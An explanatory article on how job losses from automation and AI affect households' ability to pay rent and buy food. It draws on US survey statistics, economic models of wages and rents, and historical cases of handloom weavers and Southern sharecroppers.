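# Job Loss from Automation and AI, and Its Effects on Housing Costs and Access to Food

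## How a lost wage becomes a problem with rent and food

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that employers previously paid people to do. Earlier examples include power looms, automatic telephone exchanges and industrial robots. The most recent is artificial intelligence (AI), software that can write, program, answer customers and do many other tasks that used to need a person. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will remove and how many it will create. But most working-age households pay for housing and food out of wages, so people who lose work to automation can have trouble paying for both.

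Economists use the term "displacement" for the loss of a job to a machine or program, including a job that an employer would otherwise have offered. Nobody counts displacement directly, because employers seldom record software as the reason for a layoff and jobs that are never offered leave no record. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing workers, firms or regions that adopted a technology heavily with similar ones that did not. A related measure, exposure, is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or that people already use it for. Exposure is much easier to calculate, but an occupation can be highly exposed without losing any jobs.

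How much income a household loses, and for how long, matters more to it than what caused the job loss. Rent is due whether a robot, a recession or a factory closure ended the job, so research on ordinary layoffs is relevant to job losses from AI.

Housing and food took 46.9% of the average American household's spending in 2025, the highest share in 15 years, according to *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing* (Hong, 2026). That figure is based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), which put housing at 33.9% and food at 13.0% of average annual spending of $81,905. Together they came to about 35% of average pre-tax income, which was $110,847. Housing here includes utilities, furniture and cleaning supplies, and shelter alone was about 22% of spending. The average mixes renters with owners who have paid off their mortgages. Because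 of the federal government shutdown, it rests on ten months of interviews, which the bureau reweighted to represent the full year.

The poorest households have less room in their budgets than averages for all households suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the lowest fifth by income had an average income of $18,125 and average spending of $37,935. That group includes students and retirees living on savings as well as people between jobs, so the gap does not by itself show hardship. But a household that has just lost its main wage can also end up spending more than it takes in, because its bills do not fall with its income.

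### The steps between the wage and the missed payment

Unemployment insurance is usually the first replacement for a lost wage. It is a temporary payment to people who have lost a job and have enough recent earnings to qualify. Analysts use benefit and earnings records to calculate its replacement rate, the share of the lost wage that the benefit replaces. For example, a benefit of $400 a week replaces 50% of a former weekly wage of $800. An average that covers only recipients overstates how much unemployed people as a whole get back, because some receive nothing. Graduates who never found a first job generally have no earnings record to support a claim, so they have to rely on other support from the start.

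Savings come next. *Savings and Investments*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's annual survey of household finances, reports that 55% of adults said in 2025 that they had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses. Another 15% could have covered three months by borrowing, selling assets or drawing on other savings, and 30% could not have done so by any of these means. These are shares of adults, not households, and the 55% may be too high, because only half of adults said they could meet a $2,000 expense from savings alone. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people were counting retirement money they would use only after losing a job. Of adults with family incomes of $100,000 or more, 75% had a three-month fund, compared with 21% of those with incomes below $25,000. Younger adults were also less likely to have one, at 37% of those under 30.

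Then households borrow, draw down assets meant for something else, and cut spending. Among people not yet retired, 9% of those laid off in the previous year had cashed out retirement savings, compared with 4% of the rest, and 15% had reduced their regular contributions, compared with 7%. These steps keep the rent paid for a while but reduce income in old age.

Missed rent and missed meals come last, in no fixed order. Rent is a single large sum with a legal penalty for not paying it. A family can trim its food bill by a few dollars on any day, and no creditor will object, so meals may suffer while the rent is still paid on time. Some people never miss rent because they have somewhere else to live. In the Federal Reserve's *Housing* (2026), 9% of adults neither owned nor rented their home, and about two-thirds of that group lived with their parents. A young person who cannot find work may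 be in that group and will not appear in any count of rent arrears.

In *Many Americans Are Struggling to Afford Basic Necessities*, Horowitz (2026) reported that 44% of American adults had trouble paying for at least one basic necessity in the past year. Many household budgets are therefore already tight before anyone loses a job.

### An example household

A hypothetical household has two earners, one making $3,000 a month and the other $1,800, ignoring tax. It spends $1,600 a month on rent and utilities, $900 on food and $1,600 on other bills. It has $2,000 in savings, about the middle of the range that American adults report. The higher earner then loses their job, and unemployment insurance replaces half of the lost wage.

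| Per month | Both wages | One wage and benefits | One wage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $4,800 | $3,300 | $1,800 |
| Spending | $4,100 | $4,100 | $4,100 |
| Left over or short | +$700 | −$800 | −$2,300 |
| Rent as a share of income | 33% | 48% | 89% |
| Rent and food as a share of income | 52% | 76% | 139% |

While benefits are coming in, the household is $800 short each month, and its savings last two and a half months. It could close the gap by halving its $1,600 in other bills. That would be painful and might be possible for a time, depending on how much of the $1,600 is car payments, insurance and debt. Once benefits end, the household's income is $1,800 and rent and food alone cost $2,500, so it would be $700 short even if it paid none of its other bills.

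The result depends heavily on which wage the household loses. If it had lost the $1,800 wage instead, with the same replacement rate, the gap would have been $200 a month and the savings would have lasted ten months. After that, the remaining $3,000 would still have covered rent and food. A person living alone on one wage has no second income to rely on after losing a job.

### Measuring the burden of rent

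Housing researchers call a household cost-burdened when it spends more than 30% of its income on housing, and severely cost-burdened when it spends more than half. For renters, the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies counts both rent and utilities as housing costs. It assumes that households with zero or negative income are burdened and that those who owe no rent are not.

The 30% line is a convention. *America's housing squeeze is moving into the middle class* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces it to a saying from early studies of family budgets that a month's rent should cost about a week's wages. Congress capped rents in public housing at 25% of a tenant's income in 1969 and raised the cap to 30% in 1981. The line works badly for very high and very low incomes. A family that spends 35% of a $10,000 monthly income on housing counts as burdened, though it has $6,500 left, while a family that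 spends 25% of a $2,000 income does not, though it has only $1,500 left.

By this measure, about half of American renters are burdened before any wave of AI job losses. The Congressional Research Service's *Housing Cost Burdens in 2024* reports that 49.4% of renter households and 23.9% of owners were burdened. The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *America's Rental Housing 2026* (2026) reports that 12.1 million renter households, or 26% of the total, were severely burdened in 2024, 4.6 million more than in 2001. These shares come from the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. The US Census Bureau released its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) on 29 October 2026, so analysts can now calculate newer shares.

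Burdens have grown fastest in the middle of the income range. Lichtenberg reports that 49% of renters earning between $45,000 and $74,999 were burdened in 2024, up 9.5 percentage points since 2019. The share was 83% among renters earning less than $30,000, which left little room for it to rise. The example household earns $57,600 a year from two wages, which puts it in the middle group. On its smaller wage alone, it would have $21,600 a year and fall into the group below $30,000. The Congressional Research Service found that 67.3% of renters in that group were severely burdened.

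An annual measure is slow to register a job loss. The American Community Survey covers income over the previous twelve months, so two months after the layoff it would put the example household's rent at about 35% of income, when the current figure was 48%. Rent arrears are a more immediate sign. The Federal Reserve found that 23% of renters, and a third of those with incomes under $25,000, had been behind on rent at some point in the year before its 2025 survey. *It's getting harder to afford rent in the U.S* (Lang, 2026) describes research that similarly found one in five renters struggled in 2025 to pay in full and on time.

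If arrears continue, the landlord may go to court. An eviction filing opens a court case to remove a tenant, often for unpaid rent, and researchers count filings from court records. Not every filing ends in an eviction, because the tenant may pay and stay, or move out before a hearing. Landlords also force tenants out without going to court, and court records miss those cases. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey, 2% of renters said they had moved in the previous year because of an eviction or the threat of one. That figure includes threats that never reached a judge and leaves out tenants who faced a filing but kept their home.

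### Ability to pay and the level of rents

People use "affordability" to mean both whether a particular household can pay its rent and whether rents in general are rising or falling. A layoff immediately makes rent harder for the household to pay but may not affect rents in general. In the example, rent went from 33% to 89% of the household's income even though the rent itself didn't change.

Cheaper rent would not help the household much either. If widespread job losses in the town pushed rents down by 10%, and the landlord passed the cut on at once, the household would save $160 a month, against a lost wage of $3,000. Its savings would last a little over three months instead of two and a half, and rent would still take 80% of its income once benefits ended. Sitting tenants usually have to wait for the lease to end before paying less, and moving may not save money. Renters who had moved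 in 2024 or 2025 paid a median of $1,300 a month, compared with $1,200 for all renters, according to the Federal Reserve, although the people who move may differ from those who stay.

Between 2019 and 2024, as Lichtenberg reports, American renters' median housing costs rose 38% while their incomes rose 28%, so a renter could fall behind while keeping the same job. In 2025 the median rent in the Federal Reserve survey held steady at $1,200, but the share of renters who had fallen behind rose from 21% to 23%, and from 25% to 31% among those earning $25,000 to $49,999. Harati (2026), in *Joint Center for Housing Studies’ Rental Housing Report Finds Worsening Affordability*, likewise reports that affordability worsened while the rental market cooled. Flat or falling rents are therefore poor evidence that tenants are coping. These findings don't establish that layoffs caused the arrears, since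 higher grocery or insurance prices could have had the same effect.

AI could lower some workers' incomes while raising their rents. Rents may fall in a town that loses its call centres, but they may rise in a city where well-paid AI staff gather, including for residents who have lost their jobs to AI.

### Measuring access to food

Food insecurity means limited or uncertain access to enough food for lack of money. *Household Food Security in the United States in 2024* (Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the standard American measure, which comes from a supplement to the Census Bureau's monthly labour survey. Interviewers ask households without children ten questions and households with children up to eighteen. The questions range from worrying that food would run out, to skipping meals, to going a whole day without eating, and cover only what happened in the past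 twelve months because of a lack of money. A household with three or more positive answers is food insecure. A household with six or more, or eight or more if it has children, has very low food security, which means someone has eaten less.

In 2024, 13.7% of households (18.3 million) were food insecure, including 5.4% with very low food security. A household can be food insecure even if nobody has skipped a meal. The example household would count if it sometimes worried about running out of food, sometimes did run out, and sometimes could not afford balanced meals.

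Food insufficiency is a narrower measure than food insecurity. It is based on one question about the food a household eats, and it counts households that say they sometimes or often do not have enough. Rabbitt and colleagues found that 3.8% of households answered "sometimes" and 1.0% "often" in December 2024. In the Federal Reserve survey for 2025, 8% of adults said that members of their family sometimes or often did not have enough to eat. The first survey counts households and the second counts adults, so the higher figure is not evidence of a rise. The Food Research & Action Center's *Defining Food Insecurity and Measuring it During COVID-19* (2021) compares food insufficiency to very low food security, so a figure for either should never be used as the broader rate of food insecurity.

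The distinction has become more important because the longer survey no longer exists. Douglas (2026) reports in *Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder* that the Trump administration cancelled it in September 2025, after 30 years, and that 2024 is the last year it covers. The Census Bureau still collects data on food insufficiency in a shorter survey, which the Food Research & Action Center (2026) describes as a measure of whether households have enough to eat in the short term. Michele Ver Ploeg, a former head of the food assistance branch at the Department of Agriculture's research service, told Douglas that nothing quite comparable to the cancelled survey remains. If AI layoffs push more families into food insecurity in 2026 or 2027, researchers will have no national series going back to the 1990s that shows the increase.

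## What economic models predict for wages, rents and food prices

AI can change both what a household earns and what it pays for rent and food. Economists usually model these effects separately. They use models of automation to calculate the share of a country's income that goes to workers, and models of housing to calculate how a given change in local income affects rents.

### Tasks and total wages

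A common starting point is the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). It treats production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task, and automation moves tasks from people to capital. The total that employers pay in wages is then:

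Total wages = output × labour's share of output

Automation lowers labour's share of income because people do fewer of the tasks, which is called the displacement effect. It also raises output, because firms automate where machines are cheaper, and producing more requires more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. This is called the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with database design and app development. These tasks raise labour's share again, which is called the reinstatement effect.

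In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of output equals its share of the tasks. Suppose output is 100 and people do 60% of the tasks, so total wages are 60. Machines then take over 10% of all tasks and do them 30% more cheaply. A 30% saving on a tenth of the work raises output by about 3%, while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%.

| | Output | Labour's share | Total wages | Change in wages |
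|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 | |
| Machines take 10% of tasks and save 30% | 103 | 50% | 51.5 | −14% |
| Machines take 10% of tasks and save nothing | 100 | 50% | 50 | −17% |
| Machines save 30% and new tasks lift labour's share to 58% | 103 | 58% | 59.7 | about 0 |

If automation cuts labor's share of income from 60% to 50% and raises output by 3%, total wages fall by about 14%. With initial output set at 100, the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 51.5. Output would have to rise by 20% to keep total wages from falling. New tasks for workers could also make up the loss, but they would have to restore about eight of the ten percentage points that labor's share lost.

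Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the main threat to wages comes from "so-so technologies", which replace people while saving employers little. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced human staff but is generally considered poor. The third row of the table shows the extreme case, in which machines cost as much as the people they replace. In this example, though, a 30% saving only reduces the wage loss from 17% to 14%. At savings of this size, the number of tasks that people lose affects wages much more than the amount employers save on each task.

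Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced American labour demand by about 0.48% a year, while new tasks added 0.47%, almost offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss from displacement rose to 0.70% a year and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35%. They inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, and they assumed competitive markets. If firms in fact gained market power and kept more of their income as profit, they would have counted the change as displacement.

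The model predicts total wages but not how the loss divides between lower pay and fewer jobs, which greatly affects whether households can afford rent and food. If every wage fell by 14%, the example household from the previous section would earn about $4,120 a month instead of $4,800 and could still just cover its $4,100 of spending. If one worker in seven lost their job and everyone else kept their full pay, total wages would fall by the same amount, but the households that lost their main wage could not pay their bills.

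Investment could eventually reverse some of the fall in wages caused by automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) modelled machines that are perfect substitutes for human workers. At first, each added machine lowers total human wages and raises total returns to capital by the same amount. The higher returns attract investment, and in the simplest case capital grows until wages are back where they started, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. This recovery fails if something important that workers need to be productive, such as land, is in fixed supply.

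### How rents respond to local income

When people in a town earn less, they want less housing and rents fall. Three elasticities determine how far. The income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for housing changes when income changes by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when rents rise by 1%. The housing supply elasticity is the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1%. The research note *Linking Rental Elasticities to the Distance-Regression Coefficient* derives the effect of any shift in demand by setting the change in supply equal to the change in demand. For a shift that comes from income, the rule is:

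Change in rent (%) = income elasticity × change in local income (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Albouy, Ehrlich and Liu (2016), in *Housing Demand, Cost-of-Living Inequality, and the Affordability Crisis*, found that housing demand changes less than proportionally with income and price, meaning both elasticities are below 1 in absolute value. For illustration, if the elasticities are 0.8 for income and 0.6 for price, a 5% fall in local income reduces housing demand by 4% at the old rent. In a city where supply barely adjusts, with an elasticity of 0.2, rents then fall by 5%. The lower rent raises demand by 3% and reduces supply by 1%, which closes the 4% gap between supply and demand. In a city with a supply elasticity of 1.4, rents fall by only 2%, because the housing stock shrinks by 2.8%.

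A growing city can end up with a smaller housing stock than it otherwise would have had by building fewer homes. In a town that was not growing, owners would have to demolish homes or convert them to other uses. Houses last for decades, so the lower elasticity probably better describes a place that is losing jobs.

Rents also take time to adjust. *Shortrun Response of Housing Markets to Demand Shifts* estimates that a 1% shift in rental demand changes rents by 0.26% in the short run, because vacancies adjust first. At that rate, the 4% fall in demand would lower rents by about 1%. The same study estimates that a 1% shift can change the capital value of rental property by 5%, so when demand falls, landlords may lose substantial wealth before tenants save much.

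The contrast between the two cities may be too sharp. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, compared American cities whose housing supply is elastic by standard measures with those whose supply is inelastic. From 2000 to 2020, a given rise in income went with the same growth in prices, rents and housing units in both groups. They conclude that either supply elasticities differ little between cities or the usual measures fail to capture the differences. Their estimates are all around 1, which would put the fall in rents at 2.5% in both example cities. But demand was mostly rising during the period they studied, so their results are weaker evidence about places where it falls.

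A single figure for local income can also hide opposite changes among rich and poor residents. In *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets* (2026), Louie, Mondragon and two co-authors argue that a city has no single elasticity of housing supply, because the market for cheap flats differs from the market for expensive houses. In one of their examples, only rich households become richer. More rich households move in, prices rise, and some poor households leave. If AI raised engineers' pay in a city by as much as it lowered clerks' pay, average income would not change and the rule would predict no change in rents. But the clerks could face higher rents on lower wages.

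Even where the rule works well, it describes rents in the town, not the budget of a household where someone has lost a job. A 5% fall in local income could mean one worker in twenty has lost a whole wage while the other nineteen have lost nothing. All twenty might get the same small rent cut.

### Whether cheap goods could make up for lost wages

An optimistic argument is that AI will make necessities so cheap that people can live well on much less income. It has four premises: AI lowers the cost of producing most things, competition makes firms pass the savings on to customers, housing and food are among the things that become cheaper, and people who lose work still have enough income to buy them.

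The premise about costs is most plausible for software, design and other work that AI already does. Competition is less certain. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, notes that market power can keep a price well above cost even as cost approaches zero. Some savings may also go to the owners of scarce inputs instead of customers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes this point about land, energy and computing infrastructure, which AI needs and which have other uses.

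Housing is less likely than other goods to become cheap, because nobody can make more land in the middle of a city. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if machines make labour abundant, people will compete for whatever remains scarce, so real wages will fall and the gains will go to the owners of the scarce resource. Workers can lose even if their pay buys as many manufactured goods as before, because they also need land to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city in which rich property owners take the best central locations and workers move to the edge and commute for longer. Land is also easy to tax, since a tax cannot reduce the amount of it, and Korinek and Stiglitz propose using the revenue to compensate workers.

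Rents need not rise whenever other goods get cheaper, however. Song modelled an economy with three kinds of goods: automated goods, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. People spend on land in a fixed proportion to what they spend on everything else, which leads to the identity:

Total rent = k × (total resources − resources spent on automated goods)

Here k is the ratio of spending on land to spending on everything else. Suppose k is 1, resources are worth 100 and automated goods take up 40 of them. Total rent is then 60. If automation halves the price of those goods and people buy the same amount as before, automated goods take up only 20 and rent rises to 80. If people buy twice as much, spending on automated goods stays at 40 and rent doesn't change. If they buy more than twice as much, rent falls. The price of automated goods therefore affects rent only by changing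 total spending on them. Song's model leaves out construction and migration, the subjects of the two main replies to the land objection.

AI and robots could make building much cheaper. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives a new technique that cuts construction costs as an example of an outward shift in housing supply. In a standard market, this shift leads to more homes and lower prices. But cheaper building doesn't reduce the cost of land. If land is half the cost of a new home, halving the building cost lowers the total by a quarter, provided that landowners don't raise their prices in response. Builders also need permission to build, and each year's new homes add only a little to the existing stock.

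The other reply is that people could spread out to places with plenty of land. *The Short and Long Run Effects of Remote Work* (2022) describes how working from home moves demand from city centres, where supply is inelastic, to places where building is easier, and so lowers housing costs on average. With the elasticities used earlier, a 4% shift in demand out of the less elastic city lowers rents there by 5%, while an equal percentage shift into the more elastic one raises them by only 2%. People who work at home also want more space, which partly offsets the fall in housing costs. It is also unclear how many displaced workers could move to cheaper places. In the example household, the second earner still has a job in town, and the household would lose that $1,800 a month by moving away unless the job could be done remotely.

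The last premise, that people who lose work keep enough income, fails for some households even if prices fall a long way. Once unemployment benefits end, the example household is $700 a month short of the cost of rent and food alone. If rent stayed the same, food prices would have to fall 78% to close that gap, and the household would have nothing left for other bills. In Song's model, access to land depends on a person's purchasing power and on how much land they already own, so a renter who loses a wage is at a disadvantage on both counts.

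### Why food may behave differently

It is easier to produce food cheaply than housing in a city centre. Farms need land, but not near anyone's job, and better crops and machinery can raise the output of each acre. Much of the price of food covers processing, transport and retail work, which firms can partly automate. Wealthy people also do not bid up the price of bread as they do the price of a good location. Korinek and Stiglitz note that demand for food has an income elasticity below 1, so people spend a smaller share of their income on it as they become richer.

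Local incomes also affect food prices less than they affect rents. A shop in a town that has lost jobs buys most of its stock in national or international markets, so suppliers have little reason to charge it less. Layoffs in one town may therefore lower its rents slightly and leave its food prices almost unchanged.

If automation made food cheaper everywhere, most households would benefit modestly. Food takes 13% of average American spending, so halving its price would free about 6.5% of that spending. Some of the saving could go to landlords through higher rents. People do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much, so they would spend less on food in total, and in Song's model, rents rise when that happens.

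Cheap food can also exist alongside widespread poverty. Korinek and Stiglitz attribute the Great Depression partly to rapid progress in farming. Fewer workers could produce all the food people wanted, so farm prices and incomes fell, and farming families bought fewer goods from the cities. Many workers lacked the money to move or retrain, and unemployment spread from the countryside to the towns. Economists also give other explanations of the Depression, including failures of banking and monetary policy.

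### A labour market with AI applicants

The task model assumes that people and machines end up in the work that suits them, and does not model how people search for jobs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated that search, with AI systems applying for the same jobs as people. The simulation has 300 human workers and 25 firms that each start with eight positions. A person typically manages about one application per period, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. They dismiss a person if switching to an AI worker would save more over twelve periods than the dismissal costs, and they add positions when the expected income from a new worker justifies it.

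In Fofanah's model, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI workers cost 70% of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when they cost the same as people. Firms dismiss more people when AI is cheap, about 22 per run compared with none at equal cost. But cheap AI also makes it profitable to expand, so firms grow from 250 positions to 312, and people get some of the new jobs. At equal cost, firms reach only 277 positions, and AI workers fill many of the openings because they apply more often, never hold out for higher pay and pass every screening. Even when Fofanah limited them to one application per period, unemployment rose by 8.5 points.

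The equal-cost case resembles the row in the earlier table in which machines take over tasks without lowering costs. People lose work, and no gain in productivity creates more of it. The whole loss comes through hiring, so the people who need help are those looking for a job, including new graduates who have no claim to unemployment insurance. Laws against dismissal would not protect them.

In Fofanah's simulation, customers' response to lower prices affects unemployment even more than the cost of AI does. With AI at 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when product demand responded weakly to price and by only 0.3 points when it responded very strongly. When firms could not add positions at all, it rose by 23.7 points. Fofanah writes that the results "put no numbers on real markets". Wages in the simulation cannot fall, the supply of AI applicants never runs out,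 and total unemployment after AI arrives is about 32%, many times the current American rate. The simulation is useful for showing how an AI worker that is only slightly cheaper than a person can reduce employment more than one that is much cheaper.

### Economies with many informal workers

In much of the world, people who lose a formal job cannot claim benefits while they look for another, so they take informal work, such as street selling or unregistered repairs, usually without legal protection or social insurance. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. In the model, formal firms import AI, informal businesses use only labour, and people move freely between the two. The paper simulates a 1% fall in the world price of AI.

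The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI can replace formal workers. At 0.8, AI and workers are complements, and formal jobs, informal jobs and wages all grow. At 1.5, AI replaces workers more easily, so formal employment shrinks slightly and informal work expands. The average real wage still rises, but only about a quarter as much as at 0.8. Wages rise because cheaper AI lets formal firms produce more, which raises incomes and increases spending on informal services. Formal jobs start to decline only when the elasticity reaches about 1.35, rather than 1 as in a simpler model, because firms also respond to cheap AI by investing and expanding.

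Some workers may be unable to afford rent and food even if the average wage rises. The model has a single household that supplies all the labour and receives all the income, so it cannot represent an office worker who loses a salary and earns less as a street seller. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose a version with separate households. The model's prediction for formal jobs also depends on how easily AI replaces workers, and they point out that no direct estimates of this exist for Latin America.

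### Time and individual households

The American models have a similar problem. The worked example makes assumptions about the share of tasks that machines take over, the saving they bring and the arrival of new tasks, and economists disagree about all three. A model can show that wages fall under one set of assumptions and recover under another, but not which set describes AI.

Most of these models also compare an economy before and after it has adjusted, with little attention to how long the adjustment takes. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that technology may remove jobs faster than workers can find new ones, and they cite research in which the capital stock takes decades to catch up after a major labour-saving invention. The example household's savings would run out long before that, after two and a half months. None of the models includes leases, benefit claims or missed meals, so even an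 accurate forecast of total wages would not show how many tenants will fall behind on rent. To estimate that, researchers need records of what happened to particular workers and towns, such as those used to measure the effects of industrial robots.

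## The historical record of weavers, farm tenants and telephone operators

Power looms in Britain, tractors and mechanical cotton pickers in the American South, and automatic telephone exchanges in American cities replaced large groups of workers. These changes happened long enough ago that historians can follow them from start to finish. Other work eventually appeared in each case, though often not for the people who had lost the old jobs.

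### Handloom weavers

Machines helped the weavers at first. During the 18th century, spinning machines cut the labour needed to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn from over 50,000 hours to about 300, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. People still wove the yarn by hand, mostly at home, so cheaper yarn gave the weavers more work. By 1806 Britain had 184,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade. They earned about 20 shillings a week, twice the wage in the cotton factories.

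Their weekly wage then fell to about 8 shillings by 1820 and 6 by 1830. The number of weavers kept rising, to 240,000 in 1820, and did not start to fall until after 1831. It was down to 40,000 by 1850 and 3,000 by 1862. For the first 25 years, the weavers' losses came as lower pay, so an unemployment rate would not have included most of them.

Power looms probably do not explain the whole fall in weavers' pay. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton began dropping around 1800, when people still did almost all weaving by hand, and power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so newcomers crowding into the trade may have pushed pay down before the machines did.

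Household accounts from Lancashire show how falling earnings left less money for food after rent. A family of six near Colne could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 34 in 1815 and 12 in 1833. Rent, loom repairs and similar costs fell only from 5.25 shillings to 4.25 between 1814 and 1833, so their share of earnings rose from 10% to 35%. The amount left for food, clothing and everything else fell from 46.75 shillings to 7.75. Prices also fell after 1815, so the family lost less buying power than these figures suggest.

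A parliamentary committee in 1835 measured weavers' pay in food. Around 1800, a week's income bought 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–1825 the average had fallen to 103 pounds. Potatoes dominate that average, and weavers petitioning for help had reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that witnesses with no sympathy for the weavers also described their poverty. The weavers were also working longer, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, by the 1830s, compared with four days a week in the good years.

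Hunger among the weavers was worst in slumps. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes east Lancashire in 1826, after a financial crisis. About 60,000 people there were handloom weavers, and perhaps half to three-quarters of them had too little work or none. The price of bread and cheese had doubled. Families lived on oatmeal and water, and many had already sold their furniture. That April, crowds smashed power looms for four days. The account is openly on the weavers' side and draws partly on a novel. The financial crisis caused the hunger more directly than the looms did, but decades of falling pay had left many families with nothing more to sell when the work stopped.

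By 1820 factory jobs paid better than handloom weaving, but there were few of them, and mill owners preferred to hire women and children because they could pay them less. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence. An official report of 1840, quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, describes ageing weavers with failing sight and no children at home to help, who had to keep weaving until they died.

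### Engels' pause and the cost of bread and rent

The weavers were an extreme case, and historians disagree about how British workers in general fared. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

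In Allen's explanation, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, wages recovered through investment. New machines made capital more profitable, and the share of national income going to profits rose from about 20% to over 40%. Owners invested part of those profits, and by the middle of the century Britain had enough capital for wages to grow along with output. Population growth also contributed to the pause in wage growth, because more workers needed equipment. When Allen simulated the same period without population growth, the pause disappeared.

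Food prices had a large effect on what wages could buy. In the price index that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, food made up 73.5% of a working family's budget and rent 11%. War and bad harvests raised grain prices early in the century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted imports, kept them high until 1846. American grain lowered them after 1870. Allen considers these events secondary because his model reproduces the main trends without them. But the model treats the economy as one sector, with no separate price for food, so it cannot measure how much expensive grain reduced real wages.

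Clark (2002) reports in *Shelter from the Storm* that rents for housing of a given quality rose substantially compared with other living costs. He thinks this is probably why average housing quality seems to have fallen between 1760 and 1860, even though his figures show real wages rising. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 33 privies served 7,095 people. Before the machines, according to an 1828 account in the Modern History Sourcebook, rural weavers rented a cottage with a loom workshop and a small garden, and a year's rent took about three to five weeks of a father's earnings. A family that moved from such a cottage to a mill town lost a workplace and a source of vegetables.

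The size of the pause depends on whose figures one uses. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sets out the rival estimates, including newer ones by Clark and by Humphries and Weisdorf:

| Growth in Britain, 1780–1840 | |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein (the figure Allen quotes) | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
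| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 47% |

Much of the gap between Clark's and Allen's price indexes comes from the price of bread. Clark suspected that the quality of loaves had changed, so he estimated bread prices from the price of wheat. Allen used the recorded price of a loaf whose quality was fixed by law. Acemoglu and Johnson find Allen's method more convincing, but handloom weavers' real wages fell sharply between 1806 and 1820 on either index.

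Crafts used Allen's wage series and still concluded that labour's share of national income hardly changed. That share depends on wages relative to the price of everything the country produces, and Britain produced a lot of cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Workers spent most of their money on food, so their living standards rose more slowly than that comparison implies. The right way to judge whether workers could afford rent and food is to compare wages with the cost of living. On that measure, Crafts also finds that earnings lagged, with output per worker growing 1.6 times as much as real earnings between 1770 and 1840.

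### Tenant farmers and sharecroppers

In the cotton-growing South of the United States, a family that lost its work often lost its home and food supply too. A sharecropper grew cotton on a landowner's plot in return for part of the crop, commonly half. The landowner provided a cabin, a mule, tools and the "furnish", which was food, or credit to buy it, until the harvest. Other tenants owned their mules and tools but usually lived on the land they rented.

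The Census Bureau counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930, roughly half of them white. Most had families, so several million people depended on sharecropping. The count fell to 541,000 in 1940, 347,000 in 1950 and 121,000 in 1959.

Farm policy was an important cause of the early decline in tenant farming. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, so they needed fewer tenants. Landowners were supposed to share the money with their tenants and keep them on, but officials enforced these rules weakly, and a landowner who used hired labourers instead could keep all of it. Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South*, compared counties and found that the programme displaced many sharecroppers. This effect is hard to separate from that of mechanisation, because landowners could spend the payments on tractors.

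Tractors could plough cotton fields but not pick the crop, so landowners still needed many workers at harvest. Day (1967), in *The Economics of Technological Change and the Demise of the Sharecropper*, describes two stages of displacement in the Mississippi Delta. Families first left the plantations for nearby towns and came back as day labourers to weed and pick. They kept some of their earnings but lost their cabins and the furnish, the food and supplies that landowners advanced on credit. Mechanical pickers and weedkillers then eliminated the seasonal work, and the families left for the cities.

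Jobs elsewhere also drew people away. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attribute most of the decline in hand-picking to rising wages outside farming, which made pickers scarce and machines worth buying. The timing suggests that different causes mattered in different decades. The number of sharecroppers fell by 30% in the 1930s, when northern factories were hiring few people, so farm policy and tractors are the likelier causes of that drop. War industries pulled many workers north in the 1940s. Mechanical pickers harvested only a small part of the crop in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all by the end of the 1960s.

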